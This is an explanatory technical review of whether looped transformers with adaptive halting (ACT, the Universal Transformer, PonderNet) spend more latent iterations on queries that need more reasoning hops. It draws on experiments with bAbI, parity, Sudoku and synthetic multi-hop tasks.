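# Adaptive halting and multi-hop queries: do models spend more latent iterations when a question needs more hops?

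## Hops, loops and halting: what the question asks

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, produces an answer by passing text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the hidden states from the layer below (long lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word), updates them and passes them up. In most language models the number of layers is fixed, so an easy question and a hard one get the same amount of computation before the model produces the next word. Networks with adaptive halting instead apply the same layers repeatedly and use a rule to decide when to stop, so a hard question can get more passes than an easy one.

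Difficulty has no agreed unit, but when answering a question requires chaining facts together, the number of facts is a natural measure. It is reasonable to expect a network that sets its own number of passes to make more of them when the chain is longer. But that expectation combines several claims that need different evidence, and the size of the increase depends heavily on how the network chains the facts.

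### Two-hop queries and the bridge entity

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Completing it takes two lookups. The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Each lookup is a hop, and John Lennon, whom the query doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links them. A query with k hops has k − 1 bridge entities.

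A model can write down the bridge entity ("The performer is John Lennon, whose spouse is...") and continue from its own text. The case of interest here is latent multi-hop reasoning, in which the model chains the facts inside its hidden states without writing anything between the question and the answer.

It matters a great deal whether the facts are in the prompt or in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the query "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the prompt first states that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and that his mother is Lula, the model only has to find and combine those two statements. Without them, it must retrieve both facts from its weights. Every layer can use facts in the prompt, because a transformer's attention mechanism lets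 any layer pull in information from earlier positions in the text, but a fact in the weights is available only at the layers where training happened to store it.

A correct answer does not prove that two hops took place. Yoko Ono and Imagine appear together often enough that a model might complete "The spouse of Imagine is" with her name. Biran and colleagues tested each model on shortened queries like this one and dropped every item the model still answered correctly, which removed between a tenth and a seventh of their 82,020 queries, depending on the model.

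### Why the second hop can fail

Biran and colleagues then looked for the layer at which each entity first appears. Their method copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that gets the model to describe what the state encodes. In LLaMA 2 13B, a 40-layer open model from Meta, John Lennon (or the equivalent entity in other queries) first appeared around layer 8 on average, at the position of the word "Imagine". The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. So the hops seem to happen in order, the first in lower layers and the second in higher ones.

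This order creates what one can call the late-bridge problem. By the time the network identifies "John Lennon", the computation has already passed through the lower layers. If only those layers store the fact about his marriage, the remaining layers cannot supply it, and the model fails to answer the query even though it correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is".

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues collected queries that a model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own. They took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the computation run from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures are upper estimates, because a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked. Other evidence for lateness is less consistent.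 The bridge appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two.

Yang and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method, using 45,595 two-hop prompts and three sizes of LLaMA 2. Rewording a prompt to describe the bridge entity strengthened the model's internal recall of that entity about 70 percent of the time. Strengthening the recall brought the answer closer to the model's stored knowledge of that entity about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Both effects occurred in about 40 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. Larger models were clearly better at the first hop but hardly better at the second. These figures are averages over very different kinds of question. For some combinations of relations, the two-hop pathway appeared in more than 80 percent of prompts.

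The clearest account of the mechanism comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, in which Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small eight-layer transformer on single invented facts and on two-hop combinations of most of them. After very long training, the model could handle new combinations of facts if it had seen those facts in other combinations. On facts it had only seen singly, its two-hop accuracy was still zero after two million training steps. The lower layers retrieved the first fact and the upper layers the second, so the upper layers needed their own copy of every fact that might come second. But training only pushed the upper layers to store facts that came second in some training example.

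*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), however, questions whether large language models really follow circuits in which hops line up with layers, and looks for other mechanisms that could produce the same observations. The obstacle is also not absolute. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, used the same eight-layer design but also presented each individual fact in the position where a second hop would need it. The network then learned to combine facts it had never seen combined. An ordinary transformer can therefore do this with suitable training data, at least for two hops in a synthetic world.

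### What reusing layers changes

A recurrent-depth or looped model tackles the problem through its architecture. It has one block of layers, and it applies that block to its own output. If F is the block and h₀ the embedded text, the model computes

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), and so on up to h_T,

with the same weights each time. Each application is a loop. A block of L layers run T times does as much computation as an ordinary stack of L × T layers, but it stores only L layers' worth of weights.

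For the Imagine query, looping removes the need for a second copy of the Lennon–Ono fact. Suppose the fact sits in layer 3 of the block and "John Lennon" emerges at layer 8. An ordinary network can't return to layer 3 by then, but in a looped one the state carrying "John Lennon" re-enters at layer 1 and reaches layer 3 again. Back-patching does this by hand, whereas the loop is built into the network and always returns the state from the top of the block to the bottom.

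Wang and colleagues had proposed sharing weights across layers as a remedy, and Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. A four-layer block run twice learned to combine facts it had seen only separately in training, while an ordinary eight-layer network with the same amount of computation never scored above zero.

Looping adds computation but no storage, so it helps less when a model has to recall facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a 12-layer language model run twice with an ordinary 24-layer one. The second loop closed 37 percent of the gap between a plain 12-layer model and the 24-layer one on questions answered from memory, and 56 percent on questions that came with a passage to read. A looped model gets another chance to use the facts it has stored, but it may have stored fewer than the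 24-layer model.

Looping means that depth is no longer a fixed property of the network. The weights do not determine how many times to run the block, so the model needs a halting rule, which is any procedure that sets this number. The rule can be an exit gate, a small trained layer that outputs a probability of stopping after each loop, or a hand-written test such as "stop when the prediction no longer changes". The Universal Transformer and PonderNet are early examples of trained halting. Kohli and colleagues found that their models grew less confident in correct answers when they ran for too many loops, a failure known as overthinking.

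### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The model thinks longer about harder questions" can mean at least three things.

The question can ask whether *harder queries require more loops*. This is a claim about the hidden states, and it can be tested without a halting rule. In a forced-exit test, researchers stop the model after each loop in turn and read its answer. A query's required depth is the first loop from which the answer is correct and stays correct. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) give an example with Ouro, a family of language models that run their whole stack of layers four times, using prompts that contain facts about people, boxes and colors. Accuracy on one-hop questions was close to perfect from the first loop, while accuracy on two-hop questions rose between loop 1 and loop 3 from 58 to 94 percent in the smaller model and from 65 to 99.5 percent in the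 larger one. Many of the two-hop questions therefore required a second or third loop. Mu and Wang did not use Ouro's exit gate in the experiment, so the result doesn't show when the gate would have stopped the model.

It can also mean that *a halting rule spends more loops on harder queries*. Spent depth is the number of loops the rule uses, which can be lower or higher than required depth. If a query requires three loops, a rule that stops after two produces an error, and one that stops after four wastes a loop. Spent depth can also rise with the number of hops when required depth does not. In many synthetic datasets each extra hop adds a word to the query, so a rule that responds only to length would appear to respond to hops.

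Finally, it can mean that *the model learned this allocation in training*. Showing that the model spends more loops on questions with more hops is not enough to establish that. A looped model can be trained without any stopping decisions and then given a rule that stops once it is confident. If confidence comes later on longer chains, the rule will spend more loops on them, even though a person supplied the stopping policy and the model learned only to answer. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) makes a related distinction between the sequence of hidden states that training produces and the rule that picks an exit from it. With a trained gate the two are hard to separate, because the gate's stopping probabilities usually also determine how strongly training corrects the answer at each loop. A poor result can then come from the gate, the states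 it helped to shape, or both.

### How many loops should k hops take?

If required depth rises with hops, how fast it should rise depends on the method the network uses, and at least three curves are plausible.

The simplest method looks up one fact after another, so k hops take about k steps. There is good evidence that models do this when the facts are in their weights. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two-, three- and four-hop queries about invented people. In a four-hop model, they swapped out one bridge entity at a time and measured how much the answer suffered. The first bridge mattered most in layer 1, the second mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones in higher layers.

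Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per number, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that what the model attends to does not depend on the entity in the query, and the bound holds for the worst set of relations. The bound grows linearly with k, but the constant is tiny. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, H = 12) and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound for eight hops is far below one layer. The expectation of roughly k steps therefore comes much more from the experiments than from the theorem.

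One loop may handle several hops, since the looped block usually has several layers. If it handles m hops per loop, k hops need k/m loops, rounded up. Eight hops therefore take four loops when m = 2 and three when m = 3. Kohli and colleagues' four-layer block learned chains of up to 13 hops when trained with six loops and up to 16 with eight, which suggests that about two hops per loop is realistic.

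When the facts are in the prompt, a much faster method, pointer doubling, can follow k hops in about log₂ k steps. Each fact acts as a pointer from one entity to the next. A transformer updates all positions at once, so one step can redirect every pointer to wherever its target points, two entities ahead. A second step extends this to four entities, and a third to eight. When the facts are in the weights, far fewer pointers are available to update in parallel, because the text does not list them all.

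Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied how many layers a transformer needs to make repeated hops through a string of letters. Each hop goes from the current letter to its previous occurrence, then to the letter that follows that occurrence. The first hop starts at the last letter of the string, and each later hop starts where the one before it ended. They prove that a transformer can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. One hop takes two layers and each doubling of k adds one more, so eight hops take five. Trained networks followed the same pattern, with four layers handling up to four hops, five up to eight, and six up to sixteen. If a widely held conjecture about parallel computing is true, transformers of moderate width cannot do fundamentally better than logarithmic depth on this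 task.

Saunshi and colleagues extended the result to looped models, where one layer run ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times solves the puzzle with p hops. In their experiments, a single layer run six times reached 99.9 percent accuracy on 16 hops and 99.5 percent on 32, while the same layer run once reached about 49 percent on both. The formula gives seven loops for 32 hops, but six were nearly enough. The formula describes one construction that works, and a trained network can use fewer loops.

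| Hops | One hop per loop | Two hops per loop | Pointer doubling, one-layer block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

The number of loops a model uses therefore can't be read as the number of hops it makes. A model that uses five loops on an eight-hop query may be doubling pointers, or it may be looking facts up in order at two hops per loop, with one loop to spare. The loop counts for these methods differ clearly only on long chains. Going from two hops to three adds one loop under either kind of step-by-step lookup and none under doubling, and a block that can do three hops in one pass would use the same number of loops for both, whatever its method. A constant loop count over short chains is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to adapt.

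The curves also describe what a network could do with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. The smaller Ouro model's block has 24 layers. By the formula for the letter puzzle, two hops over facts in the prompt should take three layers, a small part of one loop. Yet after its first loop, the model got 42 percent of Mu and Wang's two-hop questions wrong.

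## The Universal Transformer on bAbI stories

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reported the first direct evidence that a looped transformer runs longer on questions that need more facts in *Universal Transformers*. They trained a small transformer with a single shared block and a learned halting rule, then counted the loops it used on toy stories that end in a question. The average count rose with the number of facts the question needed. The result is old and leaves other explanations open, but it deserves a close look, partly because researchers were still testing the same halting rule in 2026.

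### A separate halting decision for every position

In each loop of the Universal Transformer, self-attention lets every position in the input collect information from all the others, and then a small network updates each position separately. The model also adds a signal to the hidden states that marks the current loop.

The halting rule is Adaptive Computation Time, or ACT. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had designed it for networks that read a sequence one item at a time. After each loop, a small halting unit reads the hidden state and outputs a value between 0 and 1. If sₙ is the state after loop n, the halting value is

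hₙ = σ(W·sₙ + b)

where W and b are trained weights and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The position stops at loop N, the first loop at which the running total of halting values reaches a threshold. Graves used 0.99, just below 1, so that a position can stop after a single loop. Whatever the total still lacked before the last loop is the remainder:

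R = 1 − (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_{N−1})

The output is a weighted average of all N states. Each state's weight is its halting value, except the last state's, which is R.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total goes from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.2, so it passes 0.99 at the third loop and N = 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The three states get weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1. The exact size of the third halting value doesn't affect the weights, as long as it takes the total past the threshold.

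Without a penalty for running longer, a network trained this way tends to run for as long as it can, because extra loops help it avoid errors. Graves therefore multiplied the ponder cost, N + R, by a time penalty that the experimenter chooses, and added the result to the training loss. In the example, the ponder cost is 3.2.

In the Universal Transformer, each position keeps its own running total. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged, and positions still running can keep reading it. The block stops when the last position halts or when it reaches a preset maximum number of steps. A single question therefore produces one ponder time for each position, and the number of loops the model runs is the largest of these.

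The code in Dehghani and colleagues' appendix differs from this description in two ways. When a position halts, the code freezes only its output and keeps updating the state that other positions read. It also blends each new state into a running result, so the three states in the example end up with weights of 0.12, 0.4 and 0.2. Neither difference changes how the code counts loops. But a position's ponder time in this code shows when its output stopped changing, which is not quite the same as how much computation its state received.

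### Ponder times for one, two and three facts

bAbI is a collection of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks, each meant to test one skill, such as counting or path-finding. Some of the tasks differ in how many supporting facts a question needs. In a two-fact example that Dehghani and colleagues give, Sandra goes to the hallway, Mary goes to the bathroom, and Mary takes the apple and drops it. The question is "Where is the apple?" This is a two-hop query with Mary as the bridge entity, and all the facts are in the prompt. The model turns each sentence into a single vector before the first loop, so a position here is a whole sentence or the question itself.

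Ponder time, averaged over all positions in all test stories, was 2.3 ± 0.8 loops for tasks with one supporting fact, 3.1 ± 1.1 for two and 3.8 ± 2.2 for three. Loops were also less evenly distributed in the harder tasks. With three supporting facts, many positions halted at loop 1 or 2 and a few ran much longer. Dehghani and colleagues concluded that the model adjusts its processing to the number of facts required and learns to ignore irrelevant facts. Consistent with this, they found that attention began nearly uniform and narrowed onto the supporting facts in later loops.

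Halting itself added little accuracy. When a single model was trained on all 20 tasks using the larger version of the dataset, the best of ten runs had an average error of 22.1 percent for an ordinary transformer, 0.47 percent for the Universal Transformer without halting, and 0.29 percent for the Universal Transformer with halting. The halting model's average error across all ten runs was 1.12 percent, so the 0.18-point difference between the two best runs could easily be luck. On the smaller version of the dataset, halting cut the number of failed tasks from eight to five, which is somewhat stronger evidence that halting helps.

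LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, provides a better-controlled comparison. The halting model averaged 8.2 loops and reached a perplexity of 142 (lower is better). Models with a fixed 6, 8 or 9 loops scored 319, 202 and 239, so the advantage didn't come simply from running more loops. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting may act as a regularizer, helping the network generalize better. If so, halting can improve accuracy without matching loops to hops very well.

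### Does the third fact cause the extra loops?

In the bAbI results, a trained halting rule uses more loops, on average, on tasks with more supporting facts. It is much less clear that the longer chain of facts causes the increase.

The increase of 0.7 or 0.8 loops per supporting fact can't be read as the number of loops per hop, partly because it compares averages over all positions. Most sentences in a long story are irrelevant to the question, but they count as much in the average as the relevant ones. If half the positions in the three-fact stories stopped after 1.5 loops on average, the other half would have to average 6.1 to produce the reported 3.8.

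The stories also differ greatly in length. The two-fact example above has four sentences, while one of the three-fact examples has 38. Length could raise or lower the average. Irrelevant sentences that halt early lower it, so the rise occurred in spite of them. But finding the right sentences is harder among 38 than among four, and some of the extra loops may have gone into that search. Separating the effect of length from the effect of the number of facts requires stories that match in length but differ in the number of facts.

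The tasks also differ in kind. The question for the 38-sentence story is "Where was the apple before the bathroom?" To answer it, the model has to work out that John was carrying the apple, find when he took it to the bathroom, and then find where he had been just before. The last step depends on the order of events, so it isn't just a third lookup like the first two, and the rise from 3.1 to 3.8 could partly reflect the difficulty of reasoning about time. The three averages may also come from different networks with separately trained halting units. Dehghani and colleagues trained some models on all the tasks together and others on one task each, and they don't specify which kind they used for the ponder times.

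Most importantly, nobody intervened on the model's computation. Forcing it to exit early would have shown whether three-fact questions needed the later loops. Without that test, the required depth is unknown and may be well below the ponder times. PonderNet, a later halting method, solved the same tasks with fewer steps.

### Known problems with ACT

ACT would be an awkward way to measure this even if the tasks had been perfectly matched, partly because of how the network learns when to halt. N is a whole number, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient (the signal used in training to determine which way to adjust each weight). Graves therefore treated N as a constant and trained only on the remainder, R. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) states that the ponder cost is differentiable only through R.

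In the earlier example, raising the first halting value from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the remainder from 0.2 to 0.1 and the ponder cost from 3.2 to 3.1. The gradient lets training follow this change. When the first value reaches 0.49, the total reaches 0.99 after only two loops, so N drops to 2, the remainder jumps to 0.51, and the cost falls abruptly from about 3.01 to 2.51. The gradient does not reflect this drop, which is the actual saving from running one fewer loop.

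The other well-known problem is the time penalty. Graves acknowledged that the networks were quite sensitive to it and that there was no obvious way to choose a good value. In his parity experiment, the network had to decide whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones, and difficulty was the number of bits it had to check. With moderate penalties, ponder time grew roughly in line with difficulty. With high penalties, it stayed flat while errors rose, and with some of the lowest, it increased sharply after about 32 bits. An experimenter who tried only one penalty could have reported any of these patterns.

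The problem seems to get worse in large models. *LT2* (2026), a paper on looped language models, describes how small changes in the penalty can switch a model from halting after one loop on every token to never halting before the cap. Its preliminary experiments reproduced such instabilities, and its models use a fixed number of loops in pretraining.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, point out that when a model decides separately for every position, a halted position can never resume. In 4 × (5 + 6) − 7, the positions outside the brackets have to wait for the sum inside, and a position that halts while waiting can no longer use the result. Halting early doesn't shorten the run either, because the model continues until the last position is finished. They tested this with a modified Universal Transformer on ListOps, a task made of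 nested list operations. The model reached 83.2 percent accuracy with a single halting decision for the whole input and 58.9 percent with one per position. Their models used a later, probabilistic version of ACT, so the result is stronger evidence against per-position halting than against Graves's formula.

### ACT on Sudoku in 2026

The developers of PonderNet called ACT unstable and its gradient biased, and many later versions of the Universal Transformer left it out. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, argues that some of the trouble comes from how researchers initialize the halting unit. Sapunov tested a single transformer layer with 3.2 million parameters and ACT on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard puzzles with 17 to 24 of the 81 cells filled in. The model ran for up to 18 loops and had memory tokens, extra positions that belong to no cell and serve as scratch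 space.

The memory tokens were essential in this design. The model solved about 2.5 percent of puzzles without them, whatever the random seed, and 56 to 57 percent on average with 8, 16 or 32 of them. Sapunov notes that other recursive architectures solve these puzzles without memory tokens, so the requirement is specific to this small model.

With the usual starting bias of zero, the halting unit outputs about 0.5, so the running total reaches 0.99 and the model stops after two loops. Graves had recommended a positive bias to prevent very long runs early in training, but that raises the output to about 0.73 and the model still stops after two loops. Most networks that started this way never learned to use enough loops. Only four of the 13 runs with a zero bias got above 20 percent accuracy, though three of the failures had no memory tokens and would have failed anyway. A bias of −3 lowers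 the initial output to about 0.05. After 18 loops the total is only about 0.9, so the model begins by using every loop and has to learn to stop sooner. With that change, every run with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens succeeded.

Sapunov then compared ACT with a fixed 18 loops, using 16 memory tokens and three seeds for each. The fixed version averaged 53.4 percent but ranged from 44.9 to 63.4. ACT without a time penalty averaged 56.9 and stayed within about a point. Those ACT runs averaged between 16.4 and 18 loops, so they hardly stopped early. Sapunov attributes their consistency to the weighted average of states, which smooths out differences between individual loops. A similar effect might explain the small accuracy gain on bAbI, in which case the gain would not show how well the model distributes its loops.

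Ponder time depends a good deal on the time penalty used in training and on the network's other resources. In one run, applying a small penalty from the start made the model collapse to 3.7 loops and 3.8 percent accuracy. When Sapunov instead phased in the same penalty over the first 20,000 training steps, the model used 11.4 loops and solved 57.0 percent of the puzzles, essentially the same share as the models that used about 17 loops. Adding memory tokens also reduced the count. In single runs with the gradual penalty, the average fell from 11.6 loops with 8 tokens to 10.3 with 32, at nearly the same accuracy. The puzzles were the same in all these runs, so ponder time can't be a measure of how many steps a problem inherently takes.

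The halting rule also stopped too early for some puzzles. The model trained with the gradual penalty solved 52 percent of puzzles at the eighteenth loop, its training maximum, and 66 percent when Sapunov forced it to run for 36 loops.

These averages don't show whether harder puzzles got more loops. In two other looped models, with different halting rules, harder puzzles did get somewhat more. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested these models on 42,023 Sudoku-Extreme boards and found a rank correlation between halting time and difficulty of about 0.36 for one and 0.20 for the other. The results were almost the same whether difficulty meant the number of blank cells or the number of times a conventional solver had to backtrack.

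### Tests with a known number of hops

Sudoku has no hop count, but a few experiments with learned halting vary the length of a chain directly. The earliest is Graves's logic task, in which a network applies between one and ten logic gates in sequence, each to the result of the previous ones. Ponder time rose gradually from five gates to ten. Below five it did not follow this pattern, and some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves suspected that the networks had learned to treat short sequences of gates as one combined operation and worked step by step only on longer ones.

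*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to a hop-controlled test of the Universal Transformer itself. The task was to decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. A restriction on attention let information cross only one edge per loop, so a query with k hops required k loops. Chen trained an ACT Universal Transformer on queries of one to five hops and tested it on up to twelve.

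Ponder time at the two endpoint nodes rose from about 3 loops at one hop to about 4.3 at six, or only around a quarter of a loop per hop. It was almost flat beyond the training range, at about 4.5 loops for eight to twelve hops. Accuracy was still at least 96 percent at six hops but fell to chance from eight onwards. A related model, for which Chen set the number of loops by hand, solved eight-hop queries perfectly. The ACT model did much better on a second task, with nested logical expressions, where it used about 10 loops when about 10 were needed and got 91 percent right.

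The six-hop result also affects how to interpret the bAbI averages. The six-hop queries needed six loops, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly, yet the average ponder time at the endpoints was only 4.3. Chen attributes this to nodes that are still running, which can keep passing information along after others have halted. Ponder times averaged over positions can therefore understate the depth of the computation.

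An experiment in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) makes length easier to rule out. It used a newer halting method that resembles ACT but has a different penalty. The model saw a shuffled list of links forming a cycle and had to find the node K steps ahead, with K between one and four. A single token specified K, so longer chains did not make the query longer. Average depth still rose with K. However, the token reveals the hop count, so a network could learn to run longer for larger K without tracking its progress along the chain. This is a real possibility because depth also rose with K in a version of the model that chose its depth before the first loop.

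Ordinary text has no such label. Moosa and colleagues added the same halting methods to a Llama-based language model and tested it on grade-school math problems with zero, one or two extra clauses. In the version that set its depth in advance, accuracy fell from 45.7 percent with no extra clauses to 24.1 percent with one and 5.8 percent with two, while average depth barely changed (6.06, 6.00 and 5.98 loops). Depth did not increase in the version that checked whether to halt after each loop, either.

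## PonderNet and learned halting distributions

ACT's output is an average over several loops, and training can adjust the number of loops only through the remainder. *PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced both the average and the remainder with a probability distribution over the step at which the network stops. Its formula became a common starting point. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places ACT, PonderNet and the exit gate of the Ouro models in one family.

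### The probability of stopping at each step

PonderNet works with any network that runs repeatedly. In a looped transformer, a step is one loop. At step n the network produces a prediction, a new hidden state and a halting value λₙ between 0 and 1. The halting value is a conditional probability, the chance of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped before. The chance of stopping at exactly step n is therefore

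pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

Suppose the first three halting values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and a fourth and last step takes whatever probability is left. The network stops at step 1 with probability 0.2. It reaches step 2 with probability 0.8 and stops there half the time, which gives 0.4. It reaches step 3 with probability 0.4 and again stops half the time, which gives 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to step 4. The expected number of steps is

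1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.4

With the same three values, ACT's running total passes its threshold at the third step, which gets the remainder, 0.3.

| Step | Halting value | Weight in ACT's average | PonderNet's probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | takes the rest | not reached | 0.2 |

Unlike ACT's step count, PonderNet's expected number of steps changes smoothly with the halting values. If λ₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the expectation falls from 2.4 to 2.225, and its gradient with respect to λ₁ can be computed exactly.

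### The training loss and the prior

If ℓₙ is the loss of the prediction at step n, PonderNet's training loss is

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + … + p_Nℓ_N + β × KL(p ‖ p_G)

The first part is the expected loss over steps. If the four steps in the example have losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected loss is 0.64. Moving 0.1 of probability from step 1 to step 3 would lower it to 0.45, so training pushes the halting values in that direction. Training also pushes each step's prediction to improve, in proportion to the step's probability. ACT instead computes a single loss on the averaged output, which can be good even when no single step's output is.

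The second part keeps the distribution close to a geometric prior, p_G, in which each step, if reached, has the same chance λ_p of being the last. Without a cap, the prior averages 1/λ_p steps. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's distribution p is from this prior, and β weights this divergence in the loss. With λ_p = 0.5 and a cap of four steps, the prior's probabilities are about 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07. The example's distribution has a KL divergence of about 0.27 from it. At β = 0.01, the weight in Banino and colleagues' experiments, that adds less than 0.003 to the loss of 0.64.

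Banino and colleagues use the prior to discourage the network from running much longer than the prior's average, and to keep some probability on every number of steps so that training keeps exploring them. The prior is the same for every question, so only the expected loss can lead the network to spend more steps on a three-hop question than on a one-hop question. The KL term pushes the halting distributions for both questions towards the prior.

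At evaluation, the network stops at each step n with probability λₙ and returns only the prediction from the step where it stops. In the example, on the same question, it stops after one step in a fifth of runs and reaches the fourth step in another fifth. A single run is therefore a poor measure of the depth a question gets, and experimenters have to average over many runs or compute the expected number of steps.

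PonderNet also makes one halting decision for the whole input instead of one per position. Banino and colleagues recommended this because attention already processes all positions together.

### Parity and bAbI

The first test was parity, with a small recurrent network and 64-entry inputs that had 1 to 64 nonzero entries. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and averaged about 3 steps. In a harder version with 96-entry inputs, the network trained on inputs with 1 to 48 nonzero entries and was tested on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and averaged about 5 steps, while ACT stayed at chance.

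Banino and colleagues interpreted the rise in average steps from 3 to 5 as adaptation to complexity. The rise is suggestive, but the two averages come from networks with different input sizes and training ranges, and every test input in the second version was longer than any in training. The halting unit may have behaved differently simply because the inputs were unfamiliar. The model also didn't need a step for each entry, since three steps were enough for inputs with dozens of entries.

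The choice of prior made little difference on parity. With λ_p = 0.1, a prior average of 10 steps, the networks still settled at about 3 steps, and only λ_p = 0.9 led to failure. ACT solved the task at only a few settings of its time penalty, and its results at those settings varied widely between random seeds.

Later work supports the idea that exposure to different numbers of steps helps a network handle longer inputs. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on up to 60. When the number of loops always equaled the number of digits, some training runs extrapolated far and others failed almost at once. Randomly varying the number of loops by up to five in either direction made the runs much more alike and raised typical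 accuracy. Kuo and colleagues also trained a stopping distribution by trial and error, using the loss at one randomly drawn loop as the reward. The learned distribution adapted to the length of the numbers, which is different from the number of hops in a question.

PonderNet used the same transformer design as the Universal Transformer and reached an average error of 0.15 percent on the bAbI story questions, compared with 0.29 percent for the Universal Transformer. Both solved all 20 tasks, and the difference in error is small compared with the variation between runs. Banino and colleagues also report that PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve the tasks and the Universal Transformer 10,161. They don't define the unit, but PonderNet's cap was 10 steps, so 1,658 can't be the count for one question. The totals suggest that PonderNet used about one-sixth as many steps. Banino and colleagues give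 no breakdown by number of supporting facts, whereas Dehghani and colleagues reported the Universal Transformer's average number of loops on bAbI separately for one, two and three facts.

### Two-link questions without step counts

The third task, paired associative inference, is much closer to a test of hops. The network has a memory of 32 image pairs, built from 16 sequences of three images. For a sequence A–B–C, the memory holds the pairs A–B and B–C, but never A–C. Each question shows a cue image and two candidates, and the network must choose the candidate from the same sequence as the cue. In a direct question, such as A–B, one stored pair gives the answer. In an indirect question, the cue is A and the answer is C, so the network must connect them through B, the bridge entity. The wrong candidate is the C of another sequence in memory, so recognizing a familiar image doesn't help.

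| Question | Links | Universal Transformer | PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 97.43% | 98.01% |
| B–C | 1 | 98.28% | 97.43% |
| A–C | 2 | 85.60% | 97.86% |

The Universal Transformer lost about 12 points on the second link, while PonderNet lost almost none. MEMO, an earlier network designed with this task in mind, reached 98.26 percent on A–C. The comparison is not tightly controlled, because Banino and colleagues took the Universal Transformer's scores from the MEMO paper and added a memory to PonderNet.

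These are accuracies, and Banino and colleagues don't report step counts for direct and indirect questions. The results are consistent with PonderNet using more steps on A–C questions, but also with it using the same number on all three kinds, enough to follow two links. Step counts would have made this an unusually clean test. Every question consists of three images, and all the facts are in memory, so longer pondering on A–C questions could not have come from a longer input.

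Learned halting also does not ensure that a network can combine operations in new ways. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) tested a PonderNet-style looped transformer on grids of colored objects. The network received a list of transformations to apply, such as moving every object up and then rotating it. After training on single transformations and some pairs, it got 81 percent of grids right on familiar combinations and 0.1 percent on new pairs. The new pairs had no more transformations than the familiar combinations, so a shortage of steps probably does not explain the gap.

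### Predicted loops and loops actually run

A language model that uses PonderNet's probabilities can draw from them at random to determine when to stop, but the more usual rule is to stop once the running total of stopping probabilities reaches a threshold such as 0.9. In the worked example, the total after three steps is 0.8, so this rule runs all four steps, although the expected number is 2.4.

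Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found the same gap in trained models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with up to eight loops per token (a word or piece of a word). Their first group of models computed halting probabilities with PonderNet's formula but trained on an average of the states from all loops, much as ACT does. The halting heads, small layers that output the probabilities, predicted an average of 3.6 to 3.8 loops per token, but under the 90 percent rule the tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9. A study that reports only the expected number of loops can therefore be far off from the number actually run.

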